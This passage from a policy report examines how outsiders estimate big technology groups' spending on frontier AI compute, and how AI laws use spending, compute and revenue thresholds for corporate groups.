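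Meta's Reality Labs is a separate segment because it sells its own products and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who allocates resources between the segments, reviews its results separately. The size of its loss, about $19 billion in 2025, does not determine this. Meta's AI laboratory can remain a department because it mostly supplies models to Meta's apps and earns little from outsiders.

Most of the cost of Meta's model development is probably in Family of Apps, a segment so profitable that even a very expensive training programme would reduce its margin only slightly. According to Meta's annual reports, the company allocates some shared research costs between its segments mostly by headcount. If those costs include any model development, part of it is charged to Reality Labs.

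Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, and it recorded about $57 billion in research and development expenses. The R&D figure is an upper limit on that year's spending on development compute, but a good part of it went to headsets and engineers' pay.

Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Azure or AWS, so outsiders estimating its frontier compute don't have to subtract large numbers of customers' chips. But they do have to separate frontier models from the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In November 2025 Meta described an advertising model it had trained at the scale of a large language model, so a count of its big training runs would include some unrelated to its frontier models.

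The split between compute for frontier AI and compute for other uses can also change after a company buys the chips. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer than expected, Meta could use the extra computing in its core business. A chip Meta buys for its AI laboratory may therefore be used mostly to rank videos.

### What Hyperion takes off the balance sheet

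Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to pay for it. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. It covers about $27 billion of buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta will rent the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend.

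Meta can leave the site after a few years, but it also promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value. This gives the investors some protection against an empty data centre.

If Meta had built the campus alone, its balance sheet would have gained about $27 billion of property and probably a lot of debt. Because Meta does not consolidate the venture, it shows only its own investment and, once the lease begins, its obligation to pay rent. If the rent were $2.5 billion a year, four years of it would total $10 billion, and the liability would be somewhat smaller because accountants discount future payments. Later years would count only if Meta were reasonably certain to extend the lease.

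The Hyperion venture pays for the campus, but Meta still has to buy or rent the machines inside, including the chips. The venture therefore obscures little of the training equipment, though it does distort estimates that start from total capital expenditure.

Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips and $40 billion on buildings, and an analyst assumes that chips are 60% of capital expenditure. If a joint venture takes over $20 billion of the buildings, the company's capital expenditure falls to $80 billion. The analyst would then estimate chip spending at $48 billion, which is 20% too low.

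### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba develops the Qwen models. From mid-2025 it reported results separately for its Chinese shopping business, its international shopping business, its cloud business and a group of other companies. It developed Qwen within the cloud business, at least until 2025, so that business's results probably included most of the development cost, along with the cost of serving customers.

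In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Like Microsoft's figure, that sum includes the machines Alibaba rents to customers.

Unlike the American groups, Alibaba reports the growth of its cloud revenue both with and without sales to its own subsidiaries. In the September quarter of 2025, total cloud revenue grew by 34% and sales to outside customers by 29%, so sales to the rest of the group must have grown by more than 34%. Those internal sales presumably included some computing for AI, but they also covered the ordinary servers behind Alibaba's shops, and their value depends on the price the cloud business charges.

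Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models, divides its business into games and social networks, advertising, and financial and business services, with a small remainder. It measures these segments by gross profit, which is calculated before research costs. In its income statement, Tencent includes research and development in general and administrative expenses. A note gives the research total, 70.7 billion yuan in 2024, but not the share spent on Hunyuan or on computing.

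Tencent's managers told analysts in 2025 that cloud revenue would have grown faster if the company had not kept scarce chips for its own use. This suggests that Tencent's own products and models get a larger share of these chips than its customers do, though that share also covers advertising and recommendations, not only the Hunyuan models.

### ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. As a private company it doesn't have to publish a segment note or hold earnings calls, so the public evidence comes mostly from journalists.

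The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026, including about 85 billion yuan for AI processors. The plan was described by unnamed sources and made before anyone knew how many Nvidia chips the American and Chinese governments would let the company buy, so the actual amount could easily be very different.

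Even an accurate figure for ByteDance's capital expenditure may leave out the data-centre capacity it rents outside China. ByteDance also uses very large numbers of chips for recommendations in its video apps.

### The six groups compared

For all six groups, the amount spent on compute to develop frontier models is unknown.

| | Where the development cost probably falls (inferred) | Closest published figure | What outsiders cannot separate (unknown) |
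|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Research expense, spread over the segments | $35.6bn of research expense, year to June 2026 (reported) | MAI's compute from other research |
| Amazon | "Technology and infrastructure", in AWS and North America | Property additions and depreciation for AWS (reported) | Nova's chips from Anthropic's and other customers' |
| Meta | Research expense, mostly in Family of Apps | About $57bn of research expense, 2025 (reported) | Frontier models from advertising and recommendations |
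| Alibaba | Mostly the cloud segment, at least until 2025 | At least 380bn yuan of infrastructure over three years (announced plan) | Qwen's development from serving and cloud customers |
| Tencent | General and administrative expenses, outside the segments | 70.7bn yuan of research expense, 2024 (reported) | Hunyuan's compute from other research |
| ByteDance | No public accounts to place it in | 160bn yuan of capital expenditure planned for 2026 (press report) | Doubao's chips from those for its video apps |

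## How well can outsiders estimate the spending?

Researchers estimate these groups' spending on frontier compute from chip sales, electricity, satellite images and leaks. They can count a large group's chips fairly well and price them roughly, but they mostly have to guess how much of the chips' time goes to developing frontier models.

### The formulas

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | Number of chips × price per chip ÷ years of use + electricity |
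| Rental price | Chip-hours × price per chip-hour |
| Chip ownership | Chips owned × share in operation × laboratory's share × development share × yearly cost per chip |

The purchase-cost method spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life, as depreciation does. The price per chip should include its share of the server, the network and ideally the building. The electricity cost is the equipment's rated power, multiplied by the fraction it actually draws, the hours of use and the price per kilowatt-hour, with some added for cooling. To estimate the cost of a single training run, a researcher multiplies the hourly cost of one chip by the run's chip-hours.

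The rental method needs only a price list, and it suits a developer that rents its chips. It usually overestimates the cost for a company that owns them, because rental prices include a cloud company's profit. Researchers who calculate chip-hours from the number of operations must also assume how efficiently the chips worked. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% of top speed for pre-training. A run at 15% costs more than twice as much as the same run at 35%.

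The ownership method is meant for whole companies. Researchers start with every chip the group owns, then subtract those not yet installed, those used by other businesses and those serving finished models. They also have to add any chips the laboratory rents from outside.

### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips for $50,000 each, including servers, networking and buildings. The total is $5 billion, or $1 billion a year when spread over five years. If the site draws 140 megawatts around the clock, it uses about 1.23 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $74 million at $0.06 each. Together, that comes to $1.074 billion a year, or about $1.23 per chip-hour.

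These prices are realistic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same cost per megawatt, a 140-megawatt site would cost $5.3 billion to build and $126 million a year to run. The running cost presumably covers more than electricity.

If the chips last four years instead of five, their yearly cost rises to $1.25 billion. The table also shows the cost of renting the same chips all year at $2 an hour.

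| Share of chip time for development | Owned, five-year life | Owned, four-year life | Rented at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $215m | $265m | $350m |
| 40% | $429m | $529m | $701m |
| 60% | $644m | $794m | $1,051m |
| All chip time | $1,074m | $1,324m | $1,752m |

Doubling the electricity price would add only 7% to the five-year total, and shortening the chips' life would add 23%. Raising the development share from 20% to 60% would triple the result, and outsiders have far less evidence about that share than about the price of electricity.

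The rental price can matter as much as the share. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and Google will pay around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Survey prices from August 2025 ranged from about $1.30 to $1.60. A researcher who applied the 2025 price to Google's lease would underestimate the cost by about two-thirds.

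### The 2024 study of training costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough early study of these costs. It started with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It then estimated the cost of their final training runs using 142 historical purchase and rental prices for chips.

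The purchase-cost method put growth in the cost of these runs at 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The rental method put it at 2.5-fold, but its cost estimates were about twice as high on average. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model.

The most expensive training runs were those of GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. OpenAI's supplier would have needed about $800 million to buy the chips and other hardware used for GPT-4. The run cost a twentieth of that because the hardware remained useful afterwards.

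On average, the AI chips made up 44% of a run's cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The study left out the cost of the buildings.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, rather than spreading the purchase price evenly over a fixed life. In the 100,000-chip example, the hardware would cost $1.38 billion in the first year, $1 billion in the second and $0.72 billion in the third. This is a better measure of what the company gives up by using new chips, but it will not match the depreciation in its accounts.

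The study also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the estimated cost, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%.

The researchers estimated total development compute by multiplying the compute for the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They based this factor partly on a remark by OPT-175B's developers that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run.

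That factor of 2.2 now looks too low for estimating a company's yearly budget. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply factors of about 4 to 10. The two measures differ somewhat, because Denain and Wu counted a company's research over a year, including work that led to no released model. Still, multiplying the compute for those companies' final training runs by 2.2 would have given only a fifth to a half of their research and development compute.

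### Has the billion-dollar run arrived?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They reached this figure by extending the trend from GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023.

By early December 2026, the published estimates had not reached that level. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours. The training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations and is the largest Epoch AI knows of.

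Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record training cost over time, using Epoch AI's estimates adjusted for inflation. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million if GPT-4 cost $40 million. If the 2024 trend had continued, the record would have been about $740 million by then.

Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, though, was well above the record of about $310 million that the trend implied for July 2025. The estimate works out at about $2 per chip-hour, which is close to a rental price, so one based on the chips' purchase cost might have been nearer the trend. The shortfall against the trend comes from the following year, for which no larger estimate has appeared.

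A lack of published data may explain much of that gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that information is limited on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. A run with five times Grok 4's compute would cost about $1.2 billion even if each operation cost half as much.

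Developers can afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such a run would take about a tenth of that quarter's spending. The forecast of billion-dollar runs is unconfirmed, but it was probably about right, and some developer may well have spent that much on a run without announcing it.

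### Where the chip counts come from

Most estimates of chip ownership start with chip makers' sales. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among its buyers, using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital expenditure. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures include Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as Nvidia's.

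Google owned the most computing power, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, with three-quarters of it in TPUs. Researchers can track TPUs through shipments from Broadcom, which helps make them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. But Alphabet now sells some TPU systems to customers, so shipments are becoming a poorer guide to how much TPU capacity Google itself owns.

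The H100 equivalent is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) compares chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s even if memory or networking slows it in practice.

Chips also spend time in warehouses and half-finished data centres. Epoch AI assumes a delay of six weeks to six months between sale and use. Because fleets are growing so quickly, that range means that anywhere from 55% to 88% of Google's chips were in operation at the end of 2025. Industry-wide problems can lengthen the delay. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

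Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used this figure and the power each type of server needs to estimate the number of chips. For sites whose owners disclose nothing, researchers can look for permits for generators or grid connections. But a permit shows how much power a site may use, and a company can ask for more than it needs or install the chips much later.

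Satellite images help with timing, because they show when buildings and cooling equipment appear. Using a model based on such images, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Images cannot show which company's model the chips are training.

Technical papers sometimes report how many chips a training run used. Meta reported training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. It later built a cluster of 100,000 for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. An outsider who assumed that this run used the whole cluster would have overestimated its size threefold.

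Leaked figures need more care. In a memo to investors, OpenAI said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending that year at about 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. But OpenAI was describing a competitor to investors it wanted money from, so its figure may be biased.

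Court records can be better evidence, because witnesses testify under oath. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But that figure was still a plan, and it covered serving models as well as developing them.

### The share that goes to the laboratory

For a diversified company, the most uncertain input is the share of its chips used to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind shows how the uncertainty builds up. The last row uses the range for the development share from the 100,000-chip example, because Google has not published its own share.

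| Input, end of 2025 | Central estimate | Range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chips, in H100 equivalents | 4.98 million | 4.25 to 5.85 million | 1.4 |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55% to 88% | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind's share, including serving its models | 46% | 32% to 67% | 2.1 |
| Development's share of that | Not known | 20% to 60% (assumed) | 3 |

The last two rows together mean that frontier development could have taken anywhere from 6% to 40% of Google's working chips.

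The 46% comes from three figures. The first, from Alphabet, is Cloud's share of the company's machine-learning compute, about half. Epoch AI then assumes that 35% of Cloud's half serves Gemini to business customers, and that 57% of the other half goes to Google DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products. Epoch AI says these two assumptions required "significant guesswork".

Other analysts disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to believe because, with half going to Cloud, it would leave only 10% for Gemini's consumer products, YouTube's recommendations, advertising and everything else.

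The evidence on Meta is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory uses 52% of the company's working chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and describes its assumption as "vibe-sy". Its sources include a few offhand remarks on a podcast.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, not generative AI, but this does not show whether generative AI got most of the AI spending, because some of the total may have been unrelated to AI. Suppose the core business took 51% and generative AI took 49%. If all of the capital expenditure was for AI, generative AI got 49% of the AI spending. If 30% of the total was unrelated to AI, and all of that was for the core business, AI spending was only 70% of the total, and generative AI's 49% was 70% of the AI spending.

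SpaceX was much easier to estimate before it had tenants for its AI chips, because xAI used nearly all of them. Epoch AI's range for xAI at the end of 2025 runs from 587,000 to 787,000 H100 equivalents, so the high end is only a third above the low end. For Google DeepMind, the high end is two and a half times the low end. Since Anthropic's lease began in May 2026, outsiders estimating SpaceX have also had to subtract the chips its tenants use.

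Converting chip counts into dollars is also harder for Google, because its TPUs had no sale price for most of their history. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one TPU v4 chip cost about $2,200 based on manufacturing alone, or about $12,100 based on the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. They settled on about $5,200. They thought the true cost of a training run on TPUs could be anywhere from one-fifth of their estimate to five times it.

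Epoch AI thinks Google now pays less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. At $1, Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100 equivalents would cost about $13.9 billion a year. If development used 20% to 60% of that compute, it would cost $2.8 billion to $8.3 billion. Including Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips widens the range to between $1.8 billion and $13.4 billion.

Alphabet's accounts suggest that the spending was probably below the $16.8 billion group-level loss for 2025. The chip-based estimate does not lower that upper limit by much, and it describes the rate of spending at the end of the year, not the total for 2025. It is more useful as a rough lower limit, which the accounts do not provide.

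### Estimates that later evidence could test

Cottier and colleagues checked their methods on two models whose costs they could learn independently. According to Meta's training log, OPT-175B took 793.5 hours to train at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, about 25% too low, and the purchase-cost method gave $0.7 million, about 65% too low. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers, cost about $1.2 million, judging from the project's budget. That is between the purchase-cost estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and the rental estimate of $2 million.

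These are decent results for single runs, but both developers had published how many chip-hours they used. Developers of today's frontier models rarely do.

Researchers can estimate a company's total compute with two independent methods and compare the results. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on its electrical power, and 1.64 million based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The same methods differed by about a third for the end of 2024. Agreement between them makes the total more credible, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI divided the chips between research and serving.

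Anthropic's prospectus allowed a partial test of that division. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts training at about 60%. The prospectus figures imply that training, research and internal use took at least 51% in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. The estimate fits these figures well, but Epoch AI based it on leaked financial figures in press reports rather than on chip counts.

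Among diversified companies, SpaceX comes closest to providing a test of outside estimates. Its prospectus put the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and 2 at about 1 gigawatt, which helped Epoch AI count the chips. But for rented computing, SpaceX gave only the yearly increase, combined with other infrastructure costs, and Epoch AI could narrow xAI's 2025 cloud bill only to between $1 billion and $2 billion. Alphabet and Meta have published nothing that outsiders could use to check the 46% and 52% shares that Epoch AI assigns to their laboratories.

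## How do AI laws use spending thresholds, and how do they treat corporate groups?

A law that applies only above a certain level of AI spending gives companies a legal reason to calculate that spending, which outsiders can only estimate. Two American legislatures have passed bills with such a threshold, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 before it took effect. Both states now use revenue thresholds instead, which are easier to check but don't show what a company spends on compute.

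### A threshold of a billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Frontier AI here means models that are trained on large and varied data and that the developer intends to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Work on Gemini would count, but work on YouTube's recommendations presumably would not, even if it used more chips.

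The amount is an illustration. A legislature could choose another figure, count only compute, or combine the two tests. Compute made up a little over 60% of research and development expense at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company that spends $1 billion on frontier research might spend only about $600 million on compute.

One argument against thresholds for single models is that training compute is getting harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, much of the compute used to serve it could count as training. If a developer cheaply trains a new model using a better design discovered by a covered model, it is unclear whether the law should cover the new model too. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

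Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. Replacing the compute threshold with a test for dangerous capabilities would encourage developers not to look for those capabilities, so that they could stay outside the law.

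Some supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare developers with banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They can approve drugs individually because a drug generally stays the same after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks seems apt, because AI developers also change their models and safeguards constantly. A law that covers developers can require regular reports on everything they are training or running, without defining when an updated model becomes a new one.

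### Splitting the spending between companies

A group that spends $1.2 billion could try to avoid the threshold by having two subsidiaries spend $600 million each. The sample statute leaves room for this, because it applies to an "individual or entity" and does not add up the spending of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with such tricks, and point to four doctrines from other fields.

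Veil piercing comes from corporate law. A parent company normally does not owe its subsidiary's debts, but a court can make it pay if it has abused the separation, for example by treating the subsidiary's money as its own. Courts do this reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York taxi owner had spread his fleet over ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the court held in 1966 that this structure alone did not make the owner personally liable.

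In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies and pays all their creditors from the pool. In *Owens Corning*, another of the cited cases, a federal appeals court refused to do this in 2005 without proof that the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs were too tangled to separate without hurting every creditor.

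Both doctrines mainly determine who pays after something has gone wrong, whereas an AI law has to determine beforehand which companies it covers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) included a version of veil piercing that did not affect which companies the bill covered. It directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would prevent recovery.

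The integrated-enterprise test from labour law is much closer to what a spending threshold needs. It treats several companies as one employer based on how connected their operations are, whether they share managers, whether one office controls labour relations, and whether they have the same owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 1965 Supreme Court case about whether a radio station was big enough for the national labour board to handle its dispute. The Court accepted that the board could combine the station's revenue with that of its sister stations. Two AI subsidiaries that share a research director, code and chips would similarly count as one enterprise spending $1.2 billion, although a legislature would probably replace the question about labour relations with one about control of research.

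Banking law uses a common-control test. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or, in the Federal Reserve's judgement, has a controlling influence over management. A regulator can often establish control from the share register, and it does not have to prove that anyone meant to evade the law. The test is harder to apply to part-owned developers. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, at about 25%, would be close to the share threshold if all of it carried votes, while Google's stake in Anthropic would not count towards the threshold because it is non-voting.

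Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that splitting one up to evade the law would be obvious. This argument is convincing, and a legislature can make evasion even harder by including affiliates in the definition from the start.

### Sorting the spending inside one company

These doctrines help determine whose spending to add together, but not what the money was for. Suppose a retailer with no subsidiaries spends $1.6 billion a year on AI research, which covers a frontier model, warehouse robots and sales forecasts. If it assigns 65% of the cost to the frontier model, it has spent $1.04 billion and the law applies, but if it assigns 60%, it has spent $960 million and the law does not apply. Because the retailer has no subsidiaries, there is no corporate veil to pierce, and the integrated-enterprise and common-control tests would still give a total of $1.6 billion.

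Deliberate evasion would also be harder to spot. People would notice a new subsidiary that employed half of the researchers, but charging idle chips to the warehouse robots looks like ordinary bookkeeping, which it often is. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "accounting shenanigans" when they state the objection, but all of their remedies concern the relationship between companies.

When a bankruptcy court cannot separate two companies' affairs, it may pool them. A spending law could similarly count all of a company's spending on AI research unless the company showed that some of it had another purpose. This would give the retailer a good reason to keep usage records, but it would be harsh on a carmaker with poor records that spent $1.6 billion on driving software and had no frontier model.

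The problem hardly matters for Alphabet, because the lowest chip-based estimate of Google DeepMind's spending on development compute, $1.8 billion a year, is well above the threshold even without salaries.

### From training costs to group revenue

SB 1047 avoided much of this difficulty by pricing the compute itself. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if, by the developer's reasonable estimate, that compute would cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute". The result didn't depend on who owned the chips, what one subsidiary charged another, or who paid for idle time.

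New York used the same approach in the first version of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which counted only "the final training run" and left out experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research and development compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a company could spend $1 billion on that compute before its final runs cost $100 million.

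The first version also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. This condition mattered only for companies that distilled other frontier models, because an ordinary frontier model already had to cost that much by itself. A distilled model could count if its final run cost more than $5 million. The bill that passed applied the $5 million minimum only to distilled models, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a minimum for any frontier model.

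| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1bn a year on frontier research | Proposal, 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100m to train the model | Vetoed, 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Over 10^26 operations, or distilled from such a model | Over $100m for final runs | Replaced before it took effect |
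| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Group revenue over $500m, for the heavier duties | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Signed July 2026, with duties from 2027 and 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Bill, as of June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | Over $5m on a model and $100m on all models in 12 months | Bill, as of June 2026 |
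| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | In force |

The details of the Massachusetts and Michigan bills come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It covers the period up to June 2026 and includes no federal bill. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state laws, and an executive order in June let companies volunteer their models for government testing before release. As CSIS describes them, neither included a spending threshold.

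The current state laws have two levels of obligation. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of their models.

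An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, including through intermediaries. The same definitions appear in the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes as final. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts universities' academic research.

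The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed used the same revenue test. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's safety rules, not what it spent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to publish a risk plan begins in January 2028.

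None of the three state laws defines control, so a court or regulator would have to decide how large a stake counts as control. The laws also don't explain how to add up a group's revenue. Suppose a group sells $450 million of goods to outsiders, and its chip-owning affiliate bills the group's AI laboratory $100 million. The group's consolidated revenue, which excludes the internal bill, is $450 million and falls below the threshold, but adding up each company's own revenue gives $550 million. Using the consolidated figure would be more sensible.

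The EU's law requires developers to record compute but sets no spending threshold. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Its technical documentation must include the computing resources used in training and the known or estimated energy use, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The Commission therefore has access to the number of operations for each model, but not to the cost or a yearly total. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not explicitly require developers to disclose even the number of operations.

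### One group under each law

Suppose a parent company sells insurance and groceries and has $40 billion in revenue. Its research subsidiary has no revenue and trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. An affiliate owns 150,000 AI chips, which the group's other businesses also use.

The research subsidiary spends $700 million a year, of which $300 million goes to staff and $400 million to chip time that the affiliate sells to it at cost. The affiliate also provides free chip time that costs the affiliate another $500 million. The subsidiary's bill for the final training run is $90 million, but the run would have cost $200 million at market prices.

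| Law or proposal | Parent | Research subsidiary | Chip-owning affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, company by company | Not covered | Not covered, at $0.7bn | Not covered, at $0.5bn |
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Covered as the developer | Probably covered as a cluster operator |
| RAISE Act, first version | Covered only if it takes over the model | Covered as a large developer | Not covered |
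| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois | Revenue counts, but no duties | Covered as a large frontier developer | Revenue counts, but no duties |
| EU AI Act | Covered if it markets the model as its own | Covered if it markets the model as its own | Not covered |

This group falls outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording without trying to avoid it. Its frontier research costs $1.2 billion, but no single company in it spends $1 billion. An affiliate clause or the integrated-enterprise test would cover the group, provided the spending total also included the free chip time.

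SB 1047 would have covered the research subsidiary, because the run cost $200 million at market prices. A law based on the $90 million the subsidiary actually paid would not have covered it. The affiliate that owns the chips would also have had duties, because the bill required anyone operating a very large computing cluster to check the identity and purpose of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. A sister company that pays for chip time is presumably a customer, though one that gets it free might not be. Those records would have given the state evidence about training from a source other than the developer.

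The first RAISE Act would also have covered the research subsidiary. But if the subsidiary had given the parent full rights to the model and kept none, the parent would have become the large developer. This could easily happen under a contract research agreement, where the company that pays for the work usually owns the results.

Under the current state laws, the group's $40 billion of revenue makes the research subsidiary a large frontier developer, even though the subsidiary itself earns nothing. How the group divides its costs doesn't affect this classification. New York will also require a disclosure statement about who owns the developer, renewed at least every two years, so the state should be able to see that the subsidiary belongs to the insurer.

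Splitting the training between subsidiaries could still expose a gap in California's law. Suppose two research subsidiaries each contribute 8 × 10^25 operations to one model. The model's total is above the threshold, but California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross it, and neither subsidiary has. The affiliate clause combines revenue but not compute. New York and Illinois define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which seems to close the gap, but SB 53, the California law, has no such phrase in its own list of definitions. A California court might well reach the same result by finding that the parent had initiated the training.

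In the EU, the duties fall on the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, whether it developed the model itself or had another company do so. The group matters more when the Commission sets a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure would be $1.2 billion if based on the group's turnover, but nothing if based on the subsidiary's alone. EU competition law usually treats a parent and a subsidiary it controls as one undertaking, and the Commission would probably argue for the same approach here.

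### What a revenue test misses

Revenue is easy to use because companies already report it and auditors have usually checked it. Anyone can look up a listed group's revenue, and a developer knows early in the year whether its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider how simple they are, how early a company can tell whether they apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

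The drawback of a revenue threshold is that a company's revenue may have little to do with its AI work. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, none of whom controls it, and spends $2 billion a year on compute. If it sells nothing, it does not count as a large frontier developer, even if its model is the most capable in the world. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover it.

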